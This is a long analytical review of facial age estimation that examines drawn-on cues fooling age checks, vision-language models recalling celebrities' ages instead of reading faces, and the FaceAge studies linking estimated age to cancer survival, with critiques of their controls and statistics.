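Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the frozen features already held enough information to separate signs of age from the drawn cues. That is plausible, but their test can't confirm it because it includes only children. A classifier that labeled everyone as under 13 would score 100%. Giving extra weight to the edited pictures pushes a classifier toward doing that, because they all show children. The results don't show how many adults the repaired models would turn away.

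The edited pictures could also teach a new shortcut. The researchers drew on children's photographs but not on those of older people, so every face with a drawn mark in the training data is a child's. A classifier could score well by detecting the overlay, both in training and on a test that uses the same overlays. This might be tolerable for stubble, because few adults at an age gate have drawn-on beards. But many women wear lipstick, and a classifier that had learned to treat it as a sign of childhood would wrongly reject them.

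If the researchers also drew beards and lipstick on adults' photographs, the marks would no longer predict the age label. They could then test the classifier on photorealistic beards that it had never trained on and report the share of adults it accepts.

Another possible fix is to remove the cue from the photograph before estimating age. In *DiffClean*, Gavas, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to erase makeup while preserving the person's identity and apparent age. They tested it on 2,556 portraits of people under 70 with simulated makeup added. Erasing the makeup raised MiVOLO's accuracy from 82.8% to 88.6% at telling whether someone was under 18. Because the test includes adults, making everyone look younger would not guarantee a high score. But the baseline is the accuracy on portraits with makeup, so the comparison does not show how accurate MiVOLO was on the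 original faces. The method also does not address beards.

### From edited photographs to real faces

All of these edits are digital. Real makeup catches the light and moves with the face, and a live check may use several frames of video. Real examples are hard to collect, and Gavas and colleagues simulated makeup partly because photographs of minors wearing real makeup would raise privacy concerns. In Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, a report on British families, one mother says an age check verified her 12-year-old son as 15 after he drew a moustache on his face.

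A single case doesn't show how often such attempts fail. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, says in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that drawn facial hair was mentioned only in focus groups, not in the survey figures. It blames poor deployments where such tricks work, and says that proper checks for a live person, limits on repeated attempts and monitoring of account behaviour would make the tricks much harder. AVPA has an interest in that conclusion and offers no test results to support it.

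The seven models are also not commercial age checks. Sarridis and colleagues note that a deployed service, which they did not test, could combine the face with account and network activity, and this might correct a wrong estimate. MiVOLO's flip rate of 61% therefore measures how often one drawn cue outweighed everything else in a child's face, not the share of children who would get past a real age check that used the model.

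## Vision-language models that recognise the person

Sarridis and colleagues found that drawn-on stubble misled the two general vision-language models (VLMs) they tested less than it misled MiVOLO, but VLMs have another shortcut. VLMs are trained on enormous numbers of pictures and texts, many about famous people, so a VLM asked for an age can recognise the person in the photograph and answer from what it learned about them. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) call this the identity shortcut in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*.

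Imgrund and colleagues give the example of an AgeDB photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32. Gemma 3, an open VLM from Google, estimated his age as 50. That is much closer to 56, his age when the model came out in March 2025, than to his age in the picture. The estimate was still 50 after they covered the photograph with heavy noise, whereas similar noise changed the model's estimate for a stranger in FG-NET from 25 to 60.

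### When a memory helps and when it misleads

A model that recognises someone can still estimate their age correctly, because a birth year and the year of the photograph together give the age, as with the film stills. Gemma 3's answer for Smith looks more like his remembered current age, with little adjustment for the photograph's date. If the model had blended a correct reading of the face (32) with his age in early 2025 (56), an answer of 50 would put three quarters of the weight on the remembered age. Remembering a face from the MORPH mugshots could hardly cause so large an error, because those photographs span only five years.

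Memory is much more useful for dating buildings than for estimating a person's age. Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked models for the construction year of buildings pictured on Wikipedia and used page views as a measure of fame. Gemini 2.0 Flash came within five years for 24% of the buildings with fewer than 100 views in a year and for 58% of those with more than 100,000. A ResNet-50 trained for the task did so for 12% and 9% of the same two groups. A remembered construction year is right for every photograph of a building, whereas a person's age depends on when the photograph was taken.

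Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, offer a reason why models rely on a person's name. They showed VLMs a face, either of a celebrity the model could name or of an invented person, and asked which of four other faces belonged to the same person. The test pictures all came from the same image generator and showed East Asian men, so the models could not use gender or ethnicity to choose. The largest Qwen3-VL model they tested chose correctly 84% of the time for celebrities and 66% for invented people, where guessing would give 25%. They conclude that a VLM turns what it sees into a word when it has one and then reasons with the word. This is probably only part of the explanation, because celebrities were still easier to match (93% against 74%) when Shahgir and colleagues compared the model's internal features directly, without asking for an answer.

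A model may not need the face to recognise someone. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the face of a public figure in well-known photographs with an artificial one and asked VLMs who was in the picture. The models still named the original person in up to 72.7% of responses. Kimi-K3 often rejected the new face when shown it alone, yet judged 63.6% of those same photographs authentic when shown them whole. The study did not test age estimation, but the result suggests that a VLM given a full photograph could recall an age from a famous scene. Cropping to the face would remove that clue.

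### Measuring the shortcut without removing it

Imgrund and colleagues define the size of the effect as the average change that recognition makes to the estimated age:

δ = average of |f(x | recognised) − f(x | not recognised)|,

where f is the VLM and x a photograph. Nobody can compute this directly, because it would take a copy of the model that had forgotten one person and nothing else. They therefore used MiVOLO as a stand-in for a model that knows nobody, and worked with CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs.

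1. Ask the VLM to name the person in a photograph. In a separate conversation, ask it whether the person has that name, and keep the photograph if it says yes.
2. Calculate how far the VLM's age estimates lie from MiVOLO's, on average, for the photographs that pass.
3. Do the same for randomly chosen CelebA photographs, to find how much the two models disagree anyway.
4. Subtract the ordinary disagreement from the disagreement on recognised people.

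| Model | Disagreement with MiVOLO, recognised people | Disagreement, random photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.48 years | 3.03 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.55 | 4.39 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.57 | 4.16 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 | 3.32 | 3.05 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 3.71 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.82 | 7.89 | −0.07 |

Only the differences for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 are clearly larger than their margins of error. Neither model size nor release date explains the order.

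The differences probably understate the shortcut. Suppose a VLM that recognises nobody is four years above MiVOLO on half the faces and four years below on the other half, so the two disagree by four years on average. If recognition adds three years to every estimate, the disagreements become seven years and one year, which still average four, so the measured difference is zero. More generally, the difference can't exceed the true δ if the ordinary disagreement is the same for recognised people as for the rest. If Gemma 3's ordinary disagreement follows a bell curve, recognition would have to shift its estimates by about four years on every recognised face to raise the average disagreement from 4.39 to 5.55 years.

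That condition may not hold. The celebrities a model recognises are probably the most photographed, with more makeup and retouching, and two age models might give more different estimates for such faces even if neither recognised them. The random photographs bias the result in the other direction, because some of them must show people the VLM recognises. The check on names is also weak. CelebA has no name labels, so the VLM was used to confirm its own answers, and Imgrund and colleagues verified ten of them by hand. All ten were correct, but that is compatible with a true rate of about 75%.

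A VLM can also disagree with MiVOLO and be right. If it recognises a youthful-looking actress and correctly gives her age as 50, while MiVOLO estimates 38, the method still attributes the twelve-year difference to the shortcut. CelebA has no age labels that could settle such cases. Photographs with known dates could, because the pattern of errors depends on how the model uses what it remembers. A model that recalls a person's current age will guess too high, and by more the older the photograph is, while one that combines the birth year with the photograph's date will be unusually accurate in every decade.

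Qwen 3.5's difference is zero, but its estimates disagree with MiVOLO's more than any other model's do. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that it uses the shortcut on all CelebA photographs, including those where it gets the name wrong, which would make the difference zero. Another possibility is that it is simply poor at estimating age. Its mean absolute error (MAE) on AgeDB was 13.5 years, more than four years higher than that of any other VLM they tested there.

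### Whether age models know anybody

The calculation assumes that MiVOLO has not memorised particular people. Imgrund and colleagues argue that its training images, which they describe as Open Images photographs and pictures from its makers' own service, are unlikely to show celebrities. But they cite the upgraded version, and Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and Tolstykh (2024) explain in *Beyond Specialization* that they enlarged its training set by about 40%, partly with public data such as LAION-5B. LAION-5B contains billions of images from the web, where famous faces are common.

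The risk still looks small, because MiVOLO never saw a name or a date of birth. Its makers' own training images are labelled with ages guessed by crowd workers. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh show a photograph of the actress Marcia Cross at about 53, whose age 43 workers misjudged by 16 years on average. If MiVOLO had memorised a few celebrities from such labels, it would have memorised how old they looked to crowd workers.

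Marshalkin's tests of whether age estimators can match faces support the same conclusion, though MiVOLO was not among the 14 networks. The tests had a legal purpose. European data protection law treats facial data as biometric if it allows or confirms a person's identification, and companies that process such data to identify people face stricter rules. US federal guidelines for identity checks accept one false match in 10,000 and recommend that a system wrongly reject fewer than 5% of pairs that show the same person. At that false match rate, the age estimators rejected 64% to 99% of such pairs, even on the easiest benchmark. When the photos were taken up to 30 years apart, they rejected 96% or more even at a false match rate a hundred times higher.

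A VLM is different because it can write out a name. An operator who uses a VLM for an age check can't rely on those results to show that the system is unable to identify anyone.

Even so, VLMs are not good at face recognition in general. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked 27 open VLMs whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 93.3% on the easiest benchmark and 66.0% on pairs 30 years apart, while a specialised face recognition network reached 99.8% and 98.3%. LLaVA 1.5 scored 50%. The identity shortcut only requires a model to name someone such as a film star, which is a different ability from matching two photographs of a stranger. The shortcut should therefore be strongest for people whose pictures appear most often on the web next to their names.

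### Steady answers under noise

An estimator seems reliable if it gives nearly the same age for a clean photograph and a damaged one. Imgrund and colleagues tested this by adding noise, blur, simulated snow and fog, heavy compression and other damage to photographs at four strengths. They measured how far each estimate moved from the one for the clean version, and scaled the result so that the harshest kinds of damage did not dominate the average.

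Adding noise shifted the age estimates of MiVOLO and an older convolutional network by about the same amount on every collection. Most VLMs' estimates shifted far less on CelebA photographs of people they recognised than on other photographs, probably because noise hides fine lines long before it makes a famous face unrecognisable. Once a model has identified the person, the age it remembers does not depend on the skin, so its estimate does not change. That estimate can still be wrong. On the Smith photograph, the model was 18 years out both with and without noise.

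A simpler explanation is that the recognised photographs were clearer. This is less likely because clearer photographs should also have made the two specialised networks' estimates steadier, and they did not.

The result doesn't extend to every collection of famous faces. AgeDB is also made up of them, yet most of the VLMs were about as unsteady on it as on photographs of strangers. Imgrund and colleagues infer that the models had not trained on AgeDB's pictures. An equally plausible explanation is that the models recognise few of AgeDB's subjects, since a model can identify a person without having seen a particular picture. The misleading steadiness was specific to photographs chosen because the model recognised the person. Testing a VLM on pictures of current film stars would therefore be badly misleading, but testing it on AgeDB would reveal most of its fragility.

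Deliberately designed changes of less than 1/255 of the brightness range, smaller than one step in an ordinary image file, reliably altered the estimates of all the models, including the specialised ones.

Imgrund and colleagues told the models to ignore what they knew about the person, or to concentrate on visual appearance, but neither instruction significantly changed the shortcut. *VLAgeBench* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision on UTKFace and FG-NET, lists sensitivity to the prompt among the weaknesses of all three, so wording can still affect age estimates in general.

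### Strangers mistaken for someone famous

Imgrund and colleagues think that the shortcut affects strangers as well as celebrities, because a model may mistake an unknown face for a known one and answer with the known person's age. This matters because most people who go through an age check are not famous.

The first evidence is the distribution of errors on FG-NET, a dataset of photos of ordinary people. MiVOLO's errors form a single peak, while those of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 form two, as though the models estimated age differently for some faces. The models could produce this pattern by mistaking some people for someone else, but also by misreading a group of scanned childhood photos for some other reason.

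They therefore examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers a VLM computes at every layer for each token (a small piece of its input). By the last token of the question, the model has processed both the picture and the request, and the activations there appear to encode the kind of task it is about to carry out. Researchers call such a set of activations a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the idea to language models that infer a task from a few worked examples, and notes that how these vectors form is poorly understood.

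Imgrund and colleagues took the activations from the first half of the layers and averaged them separately for people the model could name and people it could not. For a new photograph with activations t, they calculated

Δ = ‖t − t_unknown‖ − ‖t − t_known‖,

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two vectors. Δ is positive when the photograph lies nearer to the average for known people (their own sentence about the sign has it the wrong way round). They counted a photograph as showing signs of the shortcut if its activations would be unusual for an unknown person and not unusual for a known one, with the limit for "unusual" at a probability of 0.1.

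To test the models on faces they could not have seen in training, the study used about 200 images from videos that owners of small camera drones had shared through the drone maker's app after the models' training data ended. Qwen 3.5 showed signs of the shortcut on 17.7% of the images, Gemma 4 on 10.9% and LLaVA 1.5 on 6.8%. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL were both below 1%.

The sample is so small that 17.7% is fewer than 40 photographs. With a limit of 0.1, up to a tenth of ordinary unknown faces could also meet the first half of the test by chance, so only the figure for Qwen 3.5 is well above what false alarms could produce. Unlike the celebrity portraits, the new images are frames from outdoor video, which could change the activations for reasons unrelated to recognition. Asking the models to name the people would be a more direct check, because a model that mistakes a stranger for an actor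 should be able to give the actor's name.

The new collection also lacks true ages, so it can't be used to check whether the flagged estimates were worse. By MiVOLO's estimates, it includes only 13 people under 13 and two between 13 and 20, so it provides almost no evidence about the people age checks are meant to protect. Few children are famous, and a model that mistook a child for an adult celebrity would presumably greatly overestimate the child's age.

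### Steering the model away from recognition

Retraining a VLM to forget celebrities would take a lot of compute and could damage its other abilities. Imgrund and colleagues instead use activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs.

1. Ask the model for the age of people in a set of photographs, and record the activations at the last token of the question.
2. Average them over the people the model can name, which gives t_known, and over the others, which gives t_unknown.
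3. For a new photograph, compute the activations t as usual and replace them with t + α · (t_unknown − t_known).
4. Let the rest of the model run on the changed activations and read off the age.

In one line, with a standing for the part of the model that turns activations into an age:

f(x | not recognised) ≈ a(x, t + α · (t_unknown − t_known)).

They set α to 3, a strong correction, after trying values on separate photographs. Suppose the average known face scores 10 on some scale and the average unknown face scores 4. An α of 1 would subtract 6 and move a typical known face to 4, the average for unknown faces. An α of 3 subtracts 18 and moves it to −8. Because every photograph gets the same correction, a typical unknown face also moves, from 4 to −14, although it needed no correction.

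The table gives the MAE in years before and after steering. The last column shows how many FG-NET photographs had signs of the shortcut beforehand.

| Model | AgeDB, before | AgeDB, after | FG-NET, before | FG-NET, after | Signs of the shortcut on FG-NET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 7.06 | 7.13 | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8.94 | 7.78 | 9.03 | 7.02 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 | 8.01 | 8.36 | 6.24 | 0.0% |
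| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 | 10.72 | 8.80 | 7.17 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 5.23 | 5.08 | 1.2% |

Averaged over the ten comparisons, the error fell by 10.8%. The largest fall was 25%, for Gemma 3 on FG-NET, where the smaller of the two error peaks also shrank. The error rose for LLaVA 1.5 on FG-NET, by much less than the margin of error, and for Gemma 4 on AgeDB, by 0.23 years, well outside the margin. Gemma 4 was initially the most accurate of the five models. Perhaps information about famous people improves its estimates often enough that losing this information does more harm than good.

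The FG-NET results don't fit well with the explanation that steering works by stopping the model from mistaking strangers for celebrities. If that were how it worked, steering should help most where the mistake is most common, but LLaVA 1.5 had the most photographs with signs of the shortcut and gained nothing, while Gemma 3 had none and gained the most. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clear correlation, and suggest that LLaVA 1.5 is too weak at estimating age for any benefit from steering to show. Either their test misses most cases of mistaken identity or steering also does something else, such as lowering all the estimates.

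To help decide whether steering works by the intended mechanism, researchers could push the activations equally far in a random direction and check whether the error falls as much. They could also report whether steering raises or lowers the average estimate. On AgeDB, the error fell more for people whom the models named correctly than for others, which is some evidence for the intended mechanism.

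*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering effects vary widely from one input to the next, sometimes go in the wrong direction, and weaken when the prompt changes. Steering could therefore lower the average error in age estimation while making the estimates for some faces worse. Imgrund and colleagues used a single prompt for all the age estimates they report, so the effect may be weaker with other prompts.

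Steering also requires access to the model's activations. Anyone can steer Gemma 3, whose weights are public, but only Google can steer Gemini 3 Flash, for which the measured effect was largest. A company that buys age estimates from a closed VLM would have to ask the developer to steer the model.

### How much of the lead comes from famous faces

VLMs are nevertheless more accurate than most specialised estimators. Ren (2026), in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, compared 12 VLMs that had not been trained for the task with 22 specialised models on 1,100 photographs from eight collections. The average error was 5.65 years for the VLMs and 9.88 for the specialised models. The best VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, had an error of 4.32 years, and the best specialised model, MiVOLO, 5.10. The gap was wider for people under 18. Most specialised models misjudged 60% to 100% of them as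 adults, while the VLMs misjudged 13% to 25%.

Celebrities appear in 55% of that test's photographs, with 400 taken from AgeDB and 100 each from IMDB-WIKI and CACD2000. Ren suggests that VLMs may "cheat" on people aged 35 to 64 by connecting a person's identity with a known biography, or by recognising the visual style of an era. For this age group, the VLMs' errors stayed between four and six years, while those of specialised models often exceeded ten.

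The celebrity photographs do not explain Gemini 3 Flash's lead over MiVOLO, however, because the lead was larger on the other five collections than on the three celebrity ones. The model may still have recognised some people. Some recalled ages would be right and others decades out, and their effects could roughly cancel in an average.

Much of the gap to the other specialised models arose because Ren used each one exactly as published, mostly on collections it had not been trained on. Paplhám and Franc had found that such a change of collection can double or triple a network's error. Several of the models also sort faces into only eight or nine age groups, and their errors exceeded 13 years. Ren left out seven more models because their trained weights were no longer available or never had been.

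In 2024, Kuprashevich and colleagues avoided celebrity photographs for their main test because a VLM might recognise the people or the films. They instead used 3,062 everyday photographs from LAGENDA, labelled with viewers' guesses of age. GPT-4o had an error of 4.07 years and the upgraded MiVOLO 4.33. With the faces removed, the errors were 5.73 and 7.19, so GPT-4o's advantage was much larger when it had to rely on the body and the surroundings. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o because the researchers tested it and an earlier OpenAI model on a reduced set, having removed more than a fifth of the photographs after refusals.

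The same study also tested LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM. Its error was 5.66 years on the celebrities of IMDB-Clean and 5.19 on LAGENDA, compared with 3.97 and 3.65 for MiVOLO. Both models did about 9% worse on the celebrities, so a VLM of that generation probably gained little from knowing who they were. The study also gathered 104 difficult photographs of people whose real ages were known, mostly from social networks. On these, GPT-4o's error was 0.19 years lower than MiVOLO's, too small a difference to mean much with so few pictures.

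## Estimating the age of cancer patients from their photographs

The tests so far treat any difference between a person's estimated and real age as an error, but some cancer researchers treat it as a sign of biological age, meaning how much the body has aged, which nobody can measure directly. A 65-year-old whose face looks 75 may have a body that has aged faster than usual, and may cope badly with harsh treatment. *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* (Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to estimate biological age from one photograph. Its estimates for cancer patients were on average about five years above their real ages. Illness may have aged these patients' faces, but the network learned from portraits of celebrities, so hospital photographs could raise its estimates even for healthy people.

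### Celebrities for training, patients for testing

The researchers built FaceAge by retraining a face recognition network on 56,304 IMDB-WIKI images to predict real age. The study's abstract gives the age of the people pictured as 60 or older, but *Decoding biological age from face photographs using deep learning* (Zalay, Bontempi and colleagues), the study's 2023 preprint, gives a range of 18 to 105. The researchers aimed for 600 to 700 images for each year of age, using altered copies to even out the numbers, and checked images by hand only for people aged 60 or over. The mean absolute error in that age range was 4.09 years.

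Bontempi and colleagues deliberately used no patients for training, because a network that has learned how healthy people look at each age should overestimate the age of someone whose illness has aged them. This assumes that the celebrities in the training data were of average health, which the researchers concede is not true of all of them.

They then ran FaceAge on photographs of 6,196 cancer patients. Of these, 4,906 came from MAASTRO, a radiotherapy clinic in Maastricht, and had cancers that had not spread. The rest came from Harvard's hospitals in Boston, 573 with chest cancers and 717 with cancers that had spread to other organs. Clinic staff had photographed each patient at registration, before radiotherapy, using various ordinary digital cameras without professional lighting. The background, resolution and patient's expression varied a little.

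### People without cancer in the clinic

The training portraits could raise the age estimates for patients. If makeup, flattering light and retouching make a 65-year-old actor's skin look like that of a typical 62-year-old, the network learns to estimate 65 for such skin. It will then estimate about 68 for a typical 65-year-old in a plain hospital photograph, whether or not that person is ill.

Bontempi and colleagues acknowledge that celebrities may have had cosmetic alterations and that their photographs may be touched up, but argue that this affects only a small proportion of the photographs and that such biases average out over a large, varied collection. Averaging removes random differences, but it doesn't remove a bias that makes most of the celebrities look younger.

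A better check is to photograph people without cancer in the same clinics. The study included 535 such people from Harvard. Of these, 112 had benign conditions, such as overgrown scars or benign brain tumours, and 423 had ductal carcinoma in situ, a precancerous condition of the breast.

| People | Source of photographs | Number | Estimated age minus real age, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, aged 60 or over | Web | 671 | 0.35 (mean) |
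| Benign conditions | Harvard clinics | 112 | 1.95 (median) |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | Harvard clinics | 423 | 3.86 (median) |
| Both Harvard groups without cancer | Harvard clinics | 535 | 3.41 (median) |
| Cancer patients | Maastricht and Harvard clinics | 6,196 | 4.55 (median), 4.79 (mean) |

Clinic patients without cancer therefore show three quarters of the cancer patients' median gap, and the two groups differ by 1.14 years. This is unclear from the abstract, which gives 4.79 years as the difference from the group without cancer, but the results section gives it as the difference from the patients' own ages. The Star's *AI tool uses selfies to predict biological age and cancer survival* (2025) accordingly reported that the patients were biologically five years older than healthy peers.

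Even the 1.14-year difference may not be due to cancer. Zalay and colleagues write that the photographs of people without cancer came from the same settings and equipment as those of the cancer patients. That can be true only of the Harvard patients, and 79% of the cancer patients were in Maastricht. If FaceAge's estimates ran about 1.4 years higher in Maastricht than at Harvard for reasons unrelated to cancer, that alone would produce a difference of this size.

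Results from a later network by the same group suggest that the clinic can matter this much. In *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a median gap of 1.1 years for 38,211 radiotherapy patients at Harvard and 4.4 years for 4,892 in Maastricht. The difference between the clinics is about three times the difference between people with and without cancer in the first study. The patients themselves may differ, for example in how many smoke, but cameras and lighting are an equally plausible cause.

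The patients with ductal carcinoma in situ also had nearly as large a gap as the cancer patients, although the condition rarely makes people feel ill. Almost all people with it are women, whose makeup probably differs more between film portraits and hospital photographs than men's does. Differences in age between the groups could also contribute, because estimators tend to guess too high for younger people and too low for older people.

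The UTKFace result is a weak control because those photographs also come from the web, and DEX, a network also trained on IMDB-WIKI, produced their initial age labels. Some of the close match between predicted and labeled ages may therefore be agreement between two networks trained on the same celebrities.

In *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared photographs they had collected of cancer patients with photographs of people of similar age and sex from MegaAge, a public collection. They removed the background, but a camera and its lighting also affect the pixels of the face, so a network could separate the two groups without detecting any sign of cancer.

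### Why survival within one clinic is better evidence

Bontempi and colleagues also tested whether patients with higher estimated ages died sooner. They used a Cox model, which describes a patient's death rate at time t as

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(b · F + c · A + …),

where F is the estimated age, A the real age and h₀(t) a baseline that all patients share. The dots stand for other factors, such as sex. The result is a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two patients who differ in one factor and match in the others.

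If the clinic's camera adds s years to every patient's estimate, the first term becomes exp(b · (F + s)), which equals exp(b · s) · exp(b · F). Since exp(b · s) is the same for everyone, it becomes part of the baseline, and b does not change. A camera that adds four years to everyone can therefore create an average gap of four years, but not a link with survival inside that clinic.

In Maastricht, the death rate was 43% higher for each extra decade of estimated age, much of it because older people die sooner. After adjustment for real age, sex and type of tumour, the figure was 15% (95% confidence interval 6% to 25%), so looking older than one's age was associated with a somewhat higher death rate. The link remained statistically significant within breast, gastrointestinal and genitourinary cancers after adjustment for age and sex, but not within lung cancer.

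The Harvard results look similar, with increases of 15% per decade for chest cancers and 12% for cancers that had spread, but the Harvard models only test whether estimated age can replace real age as a predictor. They adjust for clinical factors, including how well patients could function day to day, but not for real age. Zalay and colleagues explain that only the Maastricht group was large enough to include both ages in the same model. For the chest cancers, real age gave an increase of 8% per decade, with an interval from −3% to 21%, so the advantage of estimated age is uncertain.

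### How the sickest patients could still mislead the network

The shift cancels only if it is the same for everybody. Suppose a fifth of a clinic's patients are too weak to sit at the usual spot, so staff photograph them lying down under a ceiling light that adds five years to their estimated ages. Suppose also that these patients die at twice the rate of the others, and that the network's remaining errors have a standard deviation of six years. The survival analysis would then show a death rate roughly 15% to 20% higher per decade of estimated age, about the size of the effect in Maastricht, even though illness had not aged anyone's face.

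Hair loss could have the same effect. Patients with more dangerous cancers are more likely to have had chemotherapy, which often makes hair fall out, and editing the hair in a photograph can change the age estimate by years. Zalay and colleagues report that patients treated with the aim of a cure were photographed before their first treatment. If "treatment" includes chemotherapy, hair loss from it cannot explain the Maastricht result, but if it means only radiotherapy, some breast cancer patients would already have lost their hair. Among the Harvard patients whose cancer had spread, 434 of 717 had already had at least one course of chemotherapy.

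One result counts against the lighting example. Doctors use a standard scale to rate how active a patient still is, and Bontempi and colleagues found no significant difference in the age gap between its levels. If staff took worse photographs of frail patients, those patients should have had larger gaps. But only 86 of the 1,170 rated patients in Maastricht were at the two frailest levels compared. The result also fits poorly with the idea that the gap measures illness, since one would expect the frailest patients' faces to have aged most. Bontempi and colleagues conclude that FaceAge measures something different from daily functioning.

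Smoking may also explain part of the survival link. In Maastricht, current smokers looked 2.8 years older than former smokers and people who had never smoked. The survival analysis there did not adjust for smoking, because records existed for only about a quarter of the patients. If smoking does explain part of the link, the network would be detecting real skin damage rather than using a shortcut, but a doctor could get some of the same information by asking whether the patient smokes.

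### A larger study and a network trained on deaths

Haugg and colleagues trained their new network to fill in hidden patches of more than 40 million web photographs of faces, then trained one version of it, FAHR-FaceAge, on 749,935 images labelled with ages. Its mean absolute error (MAE) on APPA-REAL was 5.1 years. They repeated the survival analysis on all 38,211 Harvard patients. After adjustment for age, sex, race, cancer type, treatment aim and technique, and calendar year, a gap ten years larger was associated with a 14% higher death rate.

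This is stronger evidence than the original study's because there are more patients and the adjustment for calendar year removes the effect of a clinic replacing its cameras. But the analysis doesn't adjust for daily functioning or previous chemotherapy, so poor photographs of the frailest patients could still contribute to the result.

The gap is also a weak predictor on its own. Its concordance index, the share of patient pairs in which the one with the higher score died first, was 0.57 for the new network and 0.52 for the original FaceAge. Chance would give 0.50. The comparison is a little unfair to both networks, since the gap alone leaves out the patient's real age.

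The same team trained a second version, FAHR-FaceSurvival, directly on clinic photographs, with each patient's survival as the label. Its scores separated patients better (a concordance index of 0.72), but it could use any feature of the picture that correlates with death, such as a pillow behind the head or an oxygen tube. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to use hospital markings in this way.

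Testing the score in another clinic addresses part of this concern. For each rise of 0.1 in the score, the death rate was 17% higher at Harvard and 9% higher in Maastricht. The link was therefore about half as strong in Maastricht, even though the analysis there adjusted for fewer other factors. Both clinics have pillows and oxygen tubes, so the remaining link could still depend on them.

Heatmaps don't settle the matter either. The maps for age estimation highlighted the forehead, the temples and the folds between nose and mouth. Sunken temples are a sign of muscle wasting, which doctors have associated with approaching death since Hippocrates. But the temples and forehead also border the hairline, so the same map would appear if the network were responding to hair loss.

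### The same face under different conditions

In 2025 the group listed tests on makeup and plastic surgery as future work, according to Technology Networks' *AI Estimates of Biological Age From Face Photos Predicts Cancer Outcomes*. Haugg and colleagues ran these tests on public photo collections showing the same person before and after cosmetic surgery, with and without makeup, or with different lighting, angles and expressions. Estimates rose by an average of 1.11 years after nose surgery but did not change significantly with makeup, lighting, angle, expression or the other operations, including facelifts.

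These results are reassuring about makeup and lighting, but they apply to FAHR-FaceAge, not the original FaceAge. An average near zero can also hide large shifts in opposite directions. The facelift result can be read as good or bad, because a network that relies on sagging skin should give a lower age after an operation that tightens it. Haugg and colleagues write that image quality, lighting and expression can still affect accuracy, and they recommend taking the photographs in a standard way.

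None of these tests covers hair loss, and none compares a web portrait with a clinic photograph of the same person. Researchers could make that comparison cheaply by photographing volunteers on one day with a clinic camera, a phone and studio lighting, and recording how far the estimates differ. The hospital group, Mass General Brigham, already runs a website where the public can submit their own pictures and receive an age estimate. Someone whose estimate is four years above their real age cannot know how much of the difference comes from the phone.

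Researchers could test whether hair loss raises the age estimates by editing hair onto photographs of bald patients, pasting the original face back in, and measuring how much the estimates fall. If the link between the estimates and survival remained after the edit, hair loss would not be its cause.

### Repeated photographs

Comparing a patient with their own earlier photograph removes everything permanent about the person, such as old sun damage or the shape of the face. In a study that Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) describes, the group used pictures of 2,276 patients who had at least two courses of radiotherapy. They calculated

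face ageing rate = (later estimated age − earlier estimated age) / (years between the photographs).

A rate of 1 means that the face aged one year per calendar year. Shavit reports in *AI tool tracks facial aging, and helps doctors gauge cancer risk* that the median patient's face aged about 40% faster than that, and that patients with higher rates died sooner. Among patients with photographs taken 10 to 365 days apart, median survival was 4.1 months for those with high rates and 6.5 months for those with lower rates.

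The median time between photographs was 286 days, so a rate of 1.4 means about 114 days of extra ageing, while the network's age estimates are typically wrong by several years. The rate is also unstable over short intervals. If two photographs are taken ten days apart and a change of lighting moves the estimate by one year, the rate is 36.5.

An average over thousands of patients can reveal a small real effect, and random noise in individual aging rates would tend to hide a link with survival. But the design doesn't remove changes that come with treatment. Patients who return for more radiotherapy may have had chemotherapy in the meantime, and those with the fastest-growing cancers may have had the most. Hair loss between the two pictures would raise the measured rate, just as new wrinkles would.

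### From a survival link to a medical decision

A fixed cut-off has the same problem as the average gap. With FAHR-FaceAge, a rule that advised gentler treatment for patients who looked at least five years older than they were would apply to 33.0% of the Harvard patients and 46.8% of those in Maastricht. The Harvard Gazette reports that 65% of more than 24,000 cancer patients in another follow-up study looked older than their age. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of seven years, a camera that added 2.7 years to each estimate would produce the same percentage.

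Bontempi and colleagues tested whether FaceAge could help doctors. Eight doctors and two other researchers judged from photographs which of 100 patients with incurable cancer would be alive in six months. Their score was 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The doctors reached 0.74 when they also had the medical charts, and 0.80 when they could see the predictions of a statistical model that combined FaceAge with facts from the chart.

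The gain from 0.74 to 0.80 can't be attributed to the face alone, because a statistical model can also combine the facts in a chart better than a doctor does. The missing comparison is the same model with real age in place of FaceAge. The researchers did replace real age with FaceAge in an older scoring system for patients near the end of life. Median survival went from 2.9 to 2.5 months in the highest-risk group and from 1.9 to 2.2 years in the lowest-risk group. Estimated age separated the patients slightly better, but the system divides people at age 60, so a constant shift in the estimates changes who falls on each side.

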